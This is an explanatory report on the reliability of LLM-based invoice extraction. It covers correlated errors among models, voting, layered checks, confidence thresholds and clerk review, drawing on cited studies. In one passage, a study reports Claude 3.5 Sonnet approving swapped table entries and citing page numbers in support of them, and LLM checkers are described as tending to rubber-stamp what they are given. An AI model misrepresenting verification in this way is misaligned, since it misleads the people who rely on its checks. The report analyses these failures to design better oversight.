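Averaging many answers from the same model removes only the variation among them. For any given question, the variation in one answer was almost unrelated to the variation in another, so the answers were independent in that sense. But the bias on each question was so large that, across all the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59. Eckhardt and Lee described this structure, in which failures are independent for any one input but not across inputs.

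The correlation ρ determines how many independent answers N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With an error correlation of 0.91, thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers. With a correlation of 0.59, thirty answers from different models would be worth about 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced its typical error by a median of only 1.7%. Without the model's bias on each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

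Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team made up only of the single most accurate model. They also let models see one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds, the spread within a team fell by 93%, but the errors shared by the whole team barely changed, so agreement after a discussion was poor evidence that the answer was right.

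The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so larger models may behave differently. Estimating an unknown quantity is also quite different from copying one from a page.

All these votes had to produce an answer, but the invoice company can pay only when two readers agree and send every other invoice to a clerk. In the example with hard and easy invoices, at most 726 misreadings a month would then get through, compared with 2,000 with one reader, but at least 2,500 more invoices would go to the clerk. A second reader can therefore be useful even if a vote would not beat the best model.

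### How large is a moderate correlation?

Herambourg and colleagues are more optimistic about combining models. On ORCA's 500 everyday calculations, the five models were right 45% to 63% of the time. When each answer was scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, the correlation between two models' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The researchers describe this as partial overlap and suggest that combinations of models could be more robust than any one of them.

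But a given correlation increases joint failures by a larger factor when failures are rare. Claude and DeepSeek had the highest correlation, 0.65, and each failed on about half of the tasks. These figures imply that both failed on about 42% of tasks, 1.6 times the 26% expected if their failures were independent. If two invoice readers each failed on 2% of invoices and had the same correlation, both would fail on 1.3%, or 33 times as many as independence predicts. Even with a correlation of 0.38, the ratio would be almost 20. The example with hard and easy invoices has a correlation of only 0.35.

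The correlation might not stay the same at a failure rate of 2%. ORCA's answer key may also make the models look more alike than they are. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose calculators supplied the correct answers. One question asks for the adult weight of a puppy that weighs 3 kg at six weeks. The expected answer comes from a rule of thumb, but a model could reasonably use another method. If several models did, they would all count as wrong.

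### A claim of 3.4 errors in a million

Some developers promise much more from voting. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the AI company Lyzr that splits a task into small steps and has at least five models carry out each one. Software groups similar answers and picks one from the largest group. If no group is large enough, more models join, up to 13 in total. The system is named after a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Patel and colleagues report that it met this standard in three business applications, including one that reconciles invoices, although each model alone was wrong 5% of the time.

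The calculation behind the claim assumes that the models' errors are independent and that models which make an error do not settle on the same wrong answer. With those assumptions, a majority of 13 models would be wrong about once in a million steps. Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors:

error rate = ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent).

Here p is the error rate of one model and ρ is the correlation between models. They put the correlation at about 0.08 for models from different families. With p = 0.05, the formula gives

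0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.000001 = 0.004,

or about 4,000 errors per million. That is more than 1,000 times the rate they report.

The true rate can be lower or higher than the formula gives, although Patel and colleagues present the formula as an upper limit. Suppose each model has an error rate of 60% on 1.25% of steps and about 4.3% on the rest. The average is still 5% and the correlation is still about 0.08, but if the wrong models agreed, a vote of 13 would be wrong on nearly 1% of steps, or almost 10,000 per million.

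They also conclude that 11 models could meet the standard with a correlation as high as 0.99, but this result comes from an algebra mistake. The correct solution allows a correlation of at most about 0.00005 with 13 models, and 11 models would miss the standard even if their errors were independent.

Adding more models when the first five disagree is a sensible way to handle occasional errors, but it does nothing when the first five agree on the same wrong answer. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct errors that all the models share, and say that it failed in their tests only when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that none of the models had. Both conditions are common in office documents, but the claim of 3.4 errors per million depends on them being extremely rare.

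### Which shared causes does a different model remove?

The benefit of a different model depends on why the readers fail together.

| Cause | Invoice example | Effect of using a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged or missing input | The scanning software turns 1,275.60 into 1,215.60 | None if both models receive the same text |
| Ambiguous document | Last month's balance appears next to the new charges | May expose the problem if the models choose differently |
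| Shared instructions | The prompt doesn't say whether to subtract credits | Small until someone rewrites the prompt |
| Similar training data | Both models read 11/12/2026 as 11 December | Uncertain |
| Shared supplier or base model | Two products use the same underlying model | Helps if the new model has a different origin |
| One model's own weakness | The model overlooks credits on the second page | Usually helps |

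The choice of model matters little when the input is at fault, as the ten hardest questions on Colombian law show. Two of them referred to a government resolution that the models had not received, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. One answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". Replacing the model would not have supplied the resolution or corrected the option.

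Weaknesses of particular models are easier to avoid. For some of the contest problems, Nogueira and colleagues found 254 solutions that were too slow, of which 209 came from four of the twelve models and none came from the strongest models. Changing the style of the prompt had little effect, but they varied only how the prompt asked the model to work, for example step by step or unconventionally. Correcting an ambiguous instruction could still remove an error from every model that reads it.

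Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than people expect. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company were about 7 percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer, and two with the same base architecture about 8 points more likely. But two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different base architectures still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

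Manrique and colleagues conclude that similar ability matters more than a shared supplier. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they grouped models by how often their answers matched, whether right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on 87% and 90% of questions, so they had to agree on at least 77% even if they never made the same mistake.

Shared training data is often the first explanation people think of, and the hardest to test. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that shared knowledge, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce the correlations they found. They flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, and removing those questions made little difference. This test doesn't distinguish between shared knowledge and features of the questions.

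The company can choose a second reader without first settling the cause. It can run both candidates on the same 5,000 invoices, have someone check the results, and count how often both are wrong and how often they give the same wrong value. If each reader misread 2% of invoices and their errors were independent, both would misread about 2 of the 5,000. If the same 5% of invoices were hard for both, as in the example, both would misread about 36.

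## What does each added check contribute?

Choosing a different second reader removes some shared errors, but both readers still depend on the same document. The company could also check that the figures in its records add up, compare the records with its own purchase orders, or limit what the payment code can do. Industries that handle dangerous materials have combined different protections for decades, and they have rules for when an extra one counts as reducing risk.

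### Layers of defence

*Defence in depth* means protecting against harm with several successive levels, so that when one fails, the next comes into play. A standard account is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It describes five levels for a nuclear plant:

1. Careful design and construction prevent abnormal operation.
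2. Control and monitoring systems detect departures from normal and correct them.
3. Safety systems stop an accident from damaging the reactor core.
4. Accident management limits the consequences if the core is at risk anyway.
5. Emergency measures outside the plant protect the public after a release.

For invoices, clear scans and instructions would roughly correspond to the first level, and recovering an overpayment would be close to the last.

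The levels are much less useful if one event can defeat several of them. The IAEA group calls independence a key element, and points out that a fire or an earthquake could cause an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it. It recommends physical separation to protect against such hazards, and different kinds of equipment to protect against shared mistakes in design or maintenance. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends the principle to small modular reactors.

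*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident that defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on a nuclear bomb. In 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. On one of them, the fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective. Only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a detonation.

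In the best-known picture of layered defence, the psychologist James Reason compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving (*Human error*, 2000). Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes come from operators' mistakes. Others come from earlier decisions about design, staffing or procedures, and can stay unnoticed for years. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces the model's development over about ten years.

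According to Reason himself, mishaps are "far from being random", because the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. A credit on the second page of an invoice is one such circumstance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, however, describes the holes in his model as opening and closing at random. *Hot cheese* mentions another criticism, that the model is too simple and static for complex systems.

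*Layer-of-protection analysis*, a method from the chemical industry, adds numbers. The analyst takes one accident scenario at a time, such as an overfilled tank, and estimates how often the event that starts it occurs. The analyst then multiplies this by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. A layer counts only if it meets three conditions:

- It is effective, meaning that it can stop this scenario by itself when it works.
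- It is independent of the event that starts the scenario and of the other layers in the calculation.
- It is auditable, meaning that tests or records can confirm its failure rate.

An alarm and an automatic shut-off valve that rely on the same level sensor would not count as two layers. Whether a check counts as a layer also depends on the scenario. A second model that reads the same damaged text is a layer against careless misreadings but not against damaged scans.

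### A check is worth its conditional miss rate

A layer of checking contributes only what it catches among the misreadings that the other layers let through. As in the fault-tree calculation, the number that matters is therefore its conditional miss rate, the share of those misreadings that it also misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, and in one case in ten if their failures always coincide.

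A check can raise many alarms yet prevent few additional errors. In the invoice example with partial overlap, the fixed rules catch 1,600 misreadings a month, but the second model also catches 1,520 of those. Adding the rules to a workflow that already has the second model therefore prevents only 80 more wrong payments a month.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) provides real figures of this kind. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in a model's notes on company filings and asked other models to find them without seeing the filings. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95. The table shows how well each of three other models would have worked as a second check.

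| Second check | Share missed of all 346 | Share missed of Gemini's 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 13% | 32% |

Every model did much worse on the errors that Gemini missed. DeepSeek would have missed about 23 of these 95 errors if its failures had been independent of Gemini's, but it missed 45. The figures count only planted errors, so they don't show how many correct numbers the models flagged.

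### What each automatic check can detect

| Check | What it can catch | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | A missing or malformed field | Any wrong value of the right type |
| Arithmetic and checksums | A garbled digit in a total or account number | A wrong value that fits the others |
| Search in the source text | An invented value | An omission, or a real value in the wrong field |
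| Comparison with outside records | A wrong amount or account, whatever the cause | An error within the tolerance, or about something not in the records |
| Second model that rereads the document | A mistake particular to the first model | Damaged text and shared mistakes |
| Second model that sees only the record | An implausible value | A plausible wrong value |
| Limits on the action | A payment above the limit | A wrong payment below it |

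Schema validation stops the malformed records, but its miss rate on the 2,000 misreadings is 100% by definition.

Arithmetic works when a document contains more numbers than it strictly needs. Suppose that the first page of the invoice gives a net price of €1,240.00, tax of €235.60 and a total of €1,475.60. The second page gives the credit of €200 and an amount due of €1,275.60. If the record had a field for each of these, code could check that

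1,240.00 + 235.60 = 1,475.60 and 1,475.60 − 200.00 = 1,275.60.

If the scanning software turned the amount due into 1,215.60, the second sum would fail, and the record would go to a clerk. But if the model overlooked the second page, it would return no credit and an amount due of €1,475.60, and both sums would pass. The check is also useless if the model calculates a blurred figure from the others, because the figures will then agree whatever is on the page. The model should only copy the numbers, and the code should do the sums.

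An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, has two check digits after the country code that let a program test for errors. The program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11 and so on), and divides by 97. The number passes if the remainder is 1. The account in the example record, DE89370400440532013000, becomes 370400440532013000131489, which passes. Changing any one digit, or swapping two different neighbouring digits, always makes the test fail. A randomly garbled number would pass about one time in 97. However, if the invoice has one valid account number in the letterhead and another in the footer, both pass, so the test can't detect that the model picked the wrong one.

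Searching for each value in the source text can catch an invented due date but not the missed credit, because €1,475.60 appears on the first page. As earlier examples showed, it also can't catch a value in the wrong field or damage already in the text. The search can raise false alarms unless it treats "30 November 2026" and "2026-11-30" as the same date.

### Information from outside the document

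A purchase order is the company's own record of what it agreed to buy and at what price. It existed before the invoice arrived, so a smudge on the invoice can't have changed it. If the order is for €1,275.60 and every reader returns €1,215.60, the amounts don't match, even though the readers agree. Such an error gets through only if the order contains the same error or the rule allows a €60 difference.

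The fault tree from earlier makes this precise. There, M was a misreading, R a miss by the fixed rules, S a miss by the second model, D a rule defect, and O damage to the text that both models use. Suppose that the company adds a third model, which also reads this text, and let V be a miss by that model. Then

T = D + (M + O)·R·(S + O)·(V + O) = D + M·R·S·V + O·R.

The third model reduces ordinary misreadings but leaves O·R exactly as it was. If the company instead adds a comparison with purchase orders, and P is a miss by that comparison, then

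T = D + (M + O)·R·(S + O)·P = D + M·R·S·P + O·R·P.

Now P appears in both combinations that involve the document. The same argument applies to a layout that every model misreads, or to a tendency they all learned from similar training data.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that when language models write and test software, fixed checks don't share the models' blind spots for the kinds of fault the checks cover. But what a check compares the work with also matters, because a mistake in the written specification passes every test based on it. Similarly, an invoice with the wrong price would pass a check against a purchase order with the same mistake.

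Outside records also have gaps. If the €200 credit is for goods the company returned, the original order still shows the full price of €1,475.60, so it matches the misreading. The company would need its record of returns to find the error. Some invoices, such as those for electricity, may have no purchase order.

The records also have to stay separate from the reading step. If the workflow adds new bank accounts to the supplier list from invoices it has read, a misread account will match the list the next time the model makes the same mistake. (Changes that someone makes on purpose raise further problems.)

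### How much do such checks catch in practice?

Yuan and Ramanathan's dark matter system combines several of these checks. In one version, a fixed pipeline produces several candidate readings of each paper, and code chooses between them. The code tests whether values are physically plausible, which can reveal that the model has labelled a mass as electronvolts when it is in millionths of an electronvolt. It also compares curves from figures with numbers in the text and refers a paper to a person if the units have no approved conversion.

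In a test of Claude Fable 5 on 329 papers, automatic checks rejected or demoted candidates on 50 papers. The comparison with the text rejected 26 curves, and the unit checks flagged 20 papers for review. Yuan and Ramanathan point out that these counts don't show how often the checks acted against a correct reading.

Many errors got through the checks. Only 20.9% of the 249 scorable curves met the standard for success, which required nearly complete coverage of the mass range and agreement within a factor of two on at least 90% of the points compared. One reason is that the checks were much looser than this standard. The comparison with the text rejected a curve only if the text gave at least two values to compare and the curve typically differed from them by more than a factor of 100, so a curve that was wrong by a factor of ten could pass. The checks were good for catching gross errors in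 units, but a company that pays invoices would need a far tighter tolerance.

Reading each paper three times reduced the error by less than 1% and tripled the cost in a test on 30 papers, most of which had difficult figures. A different version of the system, in which the model chose its own method and could check its results against the paper, succeeded on 52.6% of curves. This test compared whole workflows, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from checking.

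### A second model as a checker

A second model can read the document and produce its own record, which code compares with the first model's. Or it can check the first model's record for mistakes, with or without seeing the document.

A check made without the document can only judge whether a value is plausible. In the test by Singh and Pawar, four models caught 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. The planted amounts were 15% to 40% too high or too low. Missing the €200 credit makes the invoice amount 16% too high, near the bottom of that range. The damaged scan makes it 5% too low, a smaller error than any in the test.

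A model given a document won't necessarily use it. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. A researcher had extracted data from ten documents into a table. The team then altered the table by changing publication dates, inserting unrelated sentences, and swapping entries between rows and between columns. They gave the model the documents and the altered table and told it to compare them carefully.

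It found 2 of the 39 errors. It missed all the swapped rows and columns, which affected 40 cells, and cited page numbers from the documents to support the wrong entries. In an invoice workflow, a similar error would put the invoice date in the due-date field, and a page reference could easily persuade a clerk that the entry was correct.

The experiment was small, and the model is now about two years old. Stewart-Evans and colleagues also used a deliberately simple method, putting five documents and many questions in a single prompt. A current model that checked one invoice at a time would probably do much better. Still, the company's second model receives both the record and the document, so it could tend to approve whatever it receives too. Hiding the first record from it would prevent this, because it would have to produce its own values.

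Planted errors are convenient for testing a check, but real misreadings may be harder to spot. Ghanem proposes a *coincident-failure ratio*, which compares how often a check misses the first model's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from an independent source:

ratio = (miss rate on the first model's own mistakes) / (miss rate on independent mistakes).

A ratio of 1 indicates that the first model and the check fail independently, and a higher ratio indicates that they tend to fail together. The company's second model misses 10% of real misreadings. If it missed only 4% of errors planted at random, the ratio would be 2.5, and a company that tested only with planted errors would expect 80 misses a month instead of 200. A high ratio doesn't prove that the models have learned to make the same mistakes, since real misreadings also tend to come from more difficult documents.

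### Where should the checks go?

Singh and Pawar also tested checks at different positions in a chain of four models. The first model extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed it. The researchers planted errors after the first model. Each check was a program that compared the figures with reference values.

| Checks | Planted errors still in the final report |
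|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| At the end | 58.4% |
| At each of the three handovers | 16.2% |

The end check gained only 2.3 percentage points, which may be no more than ordinary variation between runs. It could flag errors but not correct them, whereas the checks at the handovers passed corrections to the next model. Final checks can still be useful. In the invoice workflow, for example, a check just before payment can stop the payment.

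Another of their experiments gives a better reason to check early. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the planted errors in the first model's output but only 50.9% after all four models had done their work. By then, the models had turned wrong figures into growth rates and confident prose. Singh and Pawar studied chains of models and did not test handovers in structured formats such as JSON. The invoice record keeps the amount in its own field, and ordinary code handles the later steps. But if that code combined ten invoices from one supplier into a single payment, nobody could tell from the total which amount was wrong, so the workflow should compare invoices with purchase orders before combining them.

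The three handover checks also show how misleading separate miss rates can be. The first caught 261 of the 346 errors, the second 179 and the third 37. Together they caught only 266. The second and third checks caught just 5 of the 85 errors that the first missed, so their joint miss rate on those errors was 94%.

Singh and Pawar multiply the three separate miss rates and predict that 10.6% of errors will survive, but 23.1% got past all three checks. (The final figure of 16.2% is lower because some errors disappeared from the reports without any check.) All three checks used the same method, so it isn't surprising that they missed the same errors.

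### Limits on the action

Some protections don't depend on recognising a misreading. The company could cap automatic payments, hold each payment until shortly before its due date, or arrange with suppliers to deduct overpayments from the next invoice.

A maximum payment can also stop a wrong payment caused by a defect in the rules, which no check on the record can do. In an earlier example, the company's 5 rule defects cost €10,000 each, or €50,000 a month. If no automatic payment could exceed €3,000, they could cost at most €15,000. The limit must be in a separate program that runs after the payment code, or preferably at the bank, because a limit inside the defective code might fail along with it.

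A delay helps only if there is a way to discover the error during it. A supplier might send a correction, or a weekly comparison with the accounts might reveal the error. If nobody looks at the payment again, the company makes the same mistake a week later.

Reversibility reduces the cost of each failure, not the number of failures. In the same example, 120 misreadings a month cost €200 each, or €24,000 in total. If the company recovered 80% of that money, the loss would fall to €4,800, the same as if only 24 misreadings had reached payment. But the company can recover only the overpayments it discovers, and a payment to the wrong account may be much harder to get back than one to a regular supplier.

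### Can more checks make a workflow worse?

Every check can reject correct records. Suppose the company adds a check that catches half of the 120 misreadings still reaching payment, but also flags 1% of the 97,500 correct records. It would catch 60 misreadings a month and raise 975 false alarms, or about 16 false alarms for each misreading caught. Reason lists untrustworthy alarms among the lasting weaknesses that can develop in a system's defences. When Stewart-Evans and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review data without planted errors, somebody had to read 53 proposed changes to find the 12 that seemed potentially useful.

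Extra components can also interfere with each other. In an early version of the dark matter pipeline, both the model and the code could convert units. Sometimes both or neither did, which made correct readings wrong by a factor of about 100 million. Yuan and Ramanathan solved this by having the model return the values as plotted and leaving every conversion to the code. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the handover checks almost never rejected a correct value. But in 87 of 266 cases, the next model dropped the wrong number without replacing it with the right one, and the reports' internal consistency score fell from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5.

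Added checks can also make a company complacent. If it relied on them and switched to a cheaper reading model that misread 4% of invoices instead of 2%, twice as many misreadings would reach payment, even if the new ones were no harder to catch. A new check that halved the number of misreadings reaching payment would then bring no overall improvement.

The IAEA group replies that having one level of defence doesn't justify a weakness in another. Having several defences doesn't justify running a plant with one missing, and plans for managing accidents don't justify a poor design. This is a rule for operators to follow, so it can't guarantee that they won't become complacent.

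The group also favours layers for the practical reason that their failure rates are easier to measure. When a plant has several independent levels, each one can have a moderate failure rate, which engineers can observe in operation. With fewer levels, or levels that depend on each other, each has to be so reliable that its failures are too rare to provide good data. The company can measure a miss rate of 20% from a few hundred misreadings, which is much easier than proving that a single check almost never fails. The group warns, however, that software reliability and failures with a common cause are hard to quantify.

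The objections are most convincing against checks that largely repeat one another. The company can find these by running every check on every record, even after another check has rejected it, and having clerks note which alarms were right. The results would show how many false alarms each check raised and how many misreadings it alone caught. In the example with partial overlap, the fixed rules alone catch 80 misreadings a month and the second model alone catches 280. If another check catches almost none that the others miss, the company can remove it and spare its clerks the false alarms.

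## When should the workflow stop and ask a person?

So far, a record has reached a clerk only if it failed a check. The company could also send clerks the records most likely to be wrong, even if they pass every check. It would give each record a *confidence score*, accept the record if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise put it in the queue. Researchers call this *selective prediction*.

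*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes the trade-off with two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of outputs the system accepts, and *selective error* is the share of those that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if higher-scoring outputs are more often correct, lowers selective error too.

In the example with partial overlap, 120 misreadings a month get past both checks. For simplicity, suppose the checks never flag a correct record. The company then adds a threshold that sends another 5,620 invoices to the queue, including 70 of the 120 misreadings.

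| | Accepted | Coverage | Misread among accepted | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only | 97,620 | 97.6% | 120 | 0.12% |
| Checks and threshold | 92,000 | 92.0% | 50 | 0.05% |

A better score would catch more of the 120 for the same number of reviews. The usual measure of a score's quality is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a correct output ranks above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

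A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the system can accept many fields. Harikrishnan and colleagues scored whether their system had found the right place on the page for each value. With one model and one kind of form, the score had an AUROC of 0.98. But the model had found the right place for only about 2% of the fields, so a threshold of 0.5 accepted about 1% of the fields.

### Where a confidence score can come from

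The score that takes the least computation averages the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in each value. A developer can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, or run the model several times and count how often it returns the same value. Another option is to train a small classifier on checked examples to combine several signals, such as the sharpness of the image and the value's position on the page.

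Two studies have compared these scores on business documents. In *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), Kumar, who works for the software vendor Perfios, tested GPT-4o on real invoices. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues, all from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

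| Score | Kumar | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | Not reported |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.55–0.74 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.744 | 0.54–0.73 |
| Several signals combined | 0.928 | 0.91–0.997 |

Token probabilities are a poor way to detect errors in the input. If the scanning software has garbled an amount, the model can copy the wrong figure and still give every digit a probability near 1. Repeated runs would probably all copy the same figure, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. Comparing runs also misses mistakes that the model itself makes the same way each time.

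The average also discards useful information. When Kumar trained a classifier on several statistics of the token probabilities, such as the lowest value and the spread, AUROC rose to 0.880. A classifier that used only the quality of the scanned text reached 0.896.

His full system reads each document twice with the same model. One prompt names each field to extract, which can lead the model to invent values for missing fields. With the other, the model lists the values that stand out, so it tends to miss inconspicuous ones. The two readings go wrong in different ways, so a disagreement between them suggests an error. Adding the second reading raised AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928, but this small difference could be due to chance because the test had only 267 fields, about 71 of them wrong.

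One of Kumar's headline results cannot be right as stated. He reports that when the workflow accepted 80% of fields, 99.1% of those were correct, but only 73.3% of all fields were correct. Even if the accepted 80% included every correct field, their accuracy could be at most 73.3/80, or about 92%. The paper's abstract gives 99.1% as the accuracy in the top confidence band, which is possible.

OCBC's score combines three groups of signals. The first concerns legibility, including whether the model's value matches the scanned text. The second compares the value's position with where that field appeared on similar past documents. The third includes rules, checksums and whether a second model returns the same value. In one case, a model confused a document's sender with its recipient and gave the wrong name a confidence of 0.95, while the combined score was 0.15.

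### How much could a company accept?

Jin and colleagues also measured coverage at fixed limits on selective error. The figures are percentages of fields, and the ranges cover the two models. When the models disagree, the combined score determines which model's value is used.

| Documents | Stated confidence, 5% limit | Combined score, 5% limit | Stated confidence, 10% limit | Combined score, 10% limit |
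|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.1–0.3 | 28.1 | 0.1–1.6 | 49.4 |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1–1.4 | 68.4 | 0.1–7.0 | 72.3 |
| Advertising forms | 0.1–1.5 | 41.3 | 0.1–2.9 | 70.8 |

Agreement over repeated runs did even worse than stated confidence, with at most 0.4% of fields accepted at either limit. The combined score did much better than both, even though only 52% to 64% of the models' values matched the reference.

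Both limits are far too high for payments. The invoice company's selective error is 0.12% before it uses a confidence score. A limit of 5% is about 40 times as high, and 10% is about 80 times as high, though the comparison is rough because a wrong field doesn't always change a payment. Jin and colleagues themselves describe a single wrongly approved value as a critical error. On real invoices, lowering the limit from 10% to 5% reduced coverage from 49.4% to 28.1%, and a limit of 0.1% would presumably leave much less.

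The figures are also for single fields, while a company pays whole invoices. If 49% of fields clear the threshold and a payment needs all six fields in the record, at most about half the invoices can go through. The share will be much smaller if different fields fail on different invoices. Harikrishnan and colleagues point out this limitation in their own results.

When scoring dates, the OCBC paper counts two as the same if they share at least two components, in any order. Under that rule, 15 November 2026 matches 30 November 2026 because the month and year agree, and 11 December matches 12 November because the day and month numbers are swapped. An invoice workflow would pay on the wrong day in both cases. This problem doesn't affect amounts, which had to agree to within half a cent.

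### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

It is tempting to test some thresholds on a sample and use the lowest one with an acceptable error rate. But that threshold may have looked good by luck, and the more thresholds the company tries, the more likely this becomes. *Learn-Then-Test*, the method that Jin and colleagues used, allows for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed it for any model and any score. For the invoice company, it could work as follows:

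1. Clerks check a random sample of records, called the *calibration set*. None of these records may have been used to build the score.
2. The company chooses a limit on selective error, say 1%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee is wrong, say 5%.
3. Before looking at the results, it lists the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest.
4. For each threshold, software counts the accepted records and the misreadings among them. It then calculates a *p-value*, here the probability of finding so few misreadings if the true selective error were 1%.
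5. The software moves down the list as long as the p-value is at most 0.05 and stops at the first threshold that fails. The company uses the last one that passed.

If n records are accepted and k of them are misread, the p-value is

P(at most k misreadings) = Σ C(n, i) · 0.01ⁱ · 0.99ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i records from n. Here is an invented result for 1,000 checked records:

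| Threshold | Accepted | Misread | Observed error | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 0% | 0.018 | Pass |
| 0.98 | 600 | 1 | 0.17% | 0.017 | Pass |
| 0.95 | 800 | 3 | 0.38% | 0.042 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 900 | 7 | 0.78% | 0.32 | Stop |

The company would set the threshold at 0.95 and accept about 80% of its records. At 0.90 the observed error rate is also below 1%, but this could be chance. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 900 records would still contain seven or fewer misreadings about a third of the time.

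The fixed order makes it safe to run several tests. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Without a fixed order, the company could use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% among the tests. With four tests, each p-value would have to be 0.0125 or less, and none of the thresholds would pass.

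In the simplest case, a single threshold is fixed in advance and the accepted fields contain no errors. For a 1% limit on selective error, the p-value is then 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of accepted fields. It first falls below 0.05 at n = 299, so 299 accepted fields without an error support a selective error below 1% at 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% needs 2,995. Neither of OCBC's models got that many fields right in any of the three document sets, so the data could not have supported the 0.1% limit for either model alone.

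Such guarantees can be useful when the data is easier. Geifman and El-Yaniv used an earlier method on a model that sorted small photographs into ten classes and was wrong on about 6.5% of them. They guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, an error rate below 1% on the photographs they accepted, which made up 78% of the total. On new photographs, the error rate among those accepted was 0.92%.

The guarantee applies only when future records come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Harikrishnan and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by training a score on two collections of business documents and applying it to two unfamiliar kinds of form. The score's AUROC for whether a value was right fell from 0.940 to 0.611 on the first kind of form and 0.783 on the second. With a threshold of 0.90, 94.5% of accepted values were right on the familiar documents, but only 81.9% were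 right on the first kind of form. On the second, accuracy was high, but the system accepted only 16% of fields.

A related score is meant to show whether the system found the right place on the page. Checking about 120 fields from each new kind of form restored much of that score's quality. A company that starts receiving a new kind of document should therefore expect to check a sample and set the threshold again.

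Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all accepted records. A workflow could have a selective error of 1% and still get most of one supplier's invoices wrong.

A guarantee can also cover the share of errors that the system catches. *Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that fills database tables from text and guarantees that at least a minimum share of extraction errors is flagged for correction, which limits the check's miss rate. If the company had such a guarantee at 90%, it could expect at most about 12 of the 120 remaining misreadings to get through. The check also flags some correct extractions, though the method tries to keep these false alarms low. However, Chao and colleagues allow agreement among several strong models to replace human checking when they label the training examples, so any mistakes those models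 share would count as correct.

### The clerk as a component

With the threshold in place, 8% of invoices go to the queue. At two minutes each, that is

8,000 × 2 / 60 = about 267 hours a month,

or the work of one and a half to two full-time clerks. The threshold alone accounts for 187 of those hours.

The earlier total of 125 wrong payments assumed that clerks correct every misreading in the queue. But clerks miss errors too, and they may miss many, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Clerks could do considerably better, because a wrong amount next to a picture of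 the invoice may be easier to spot than an error in a fluent message.

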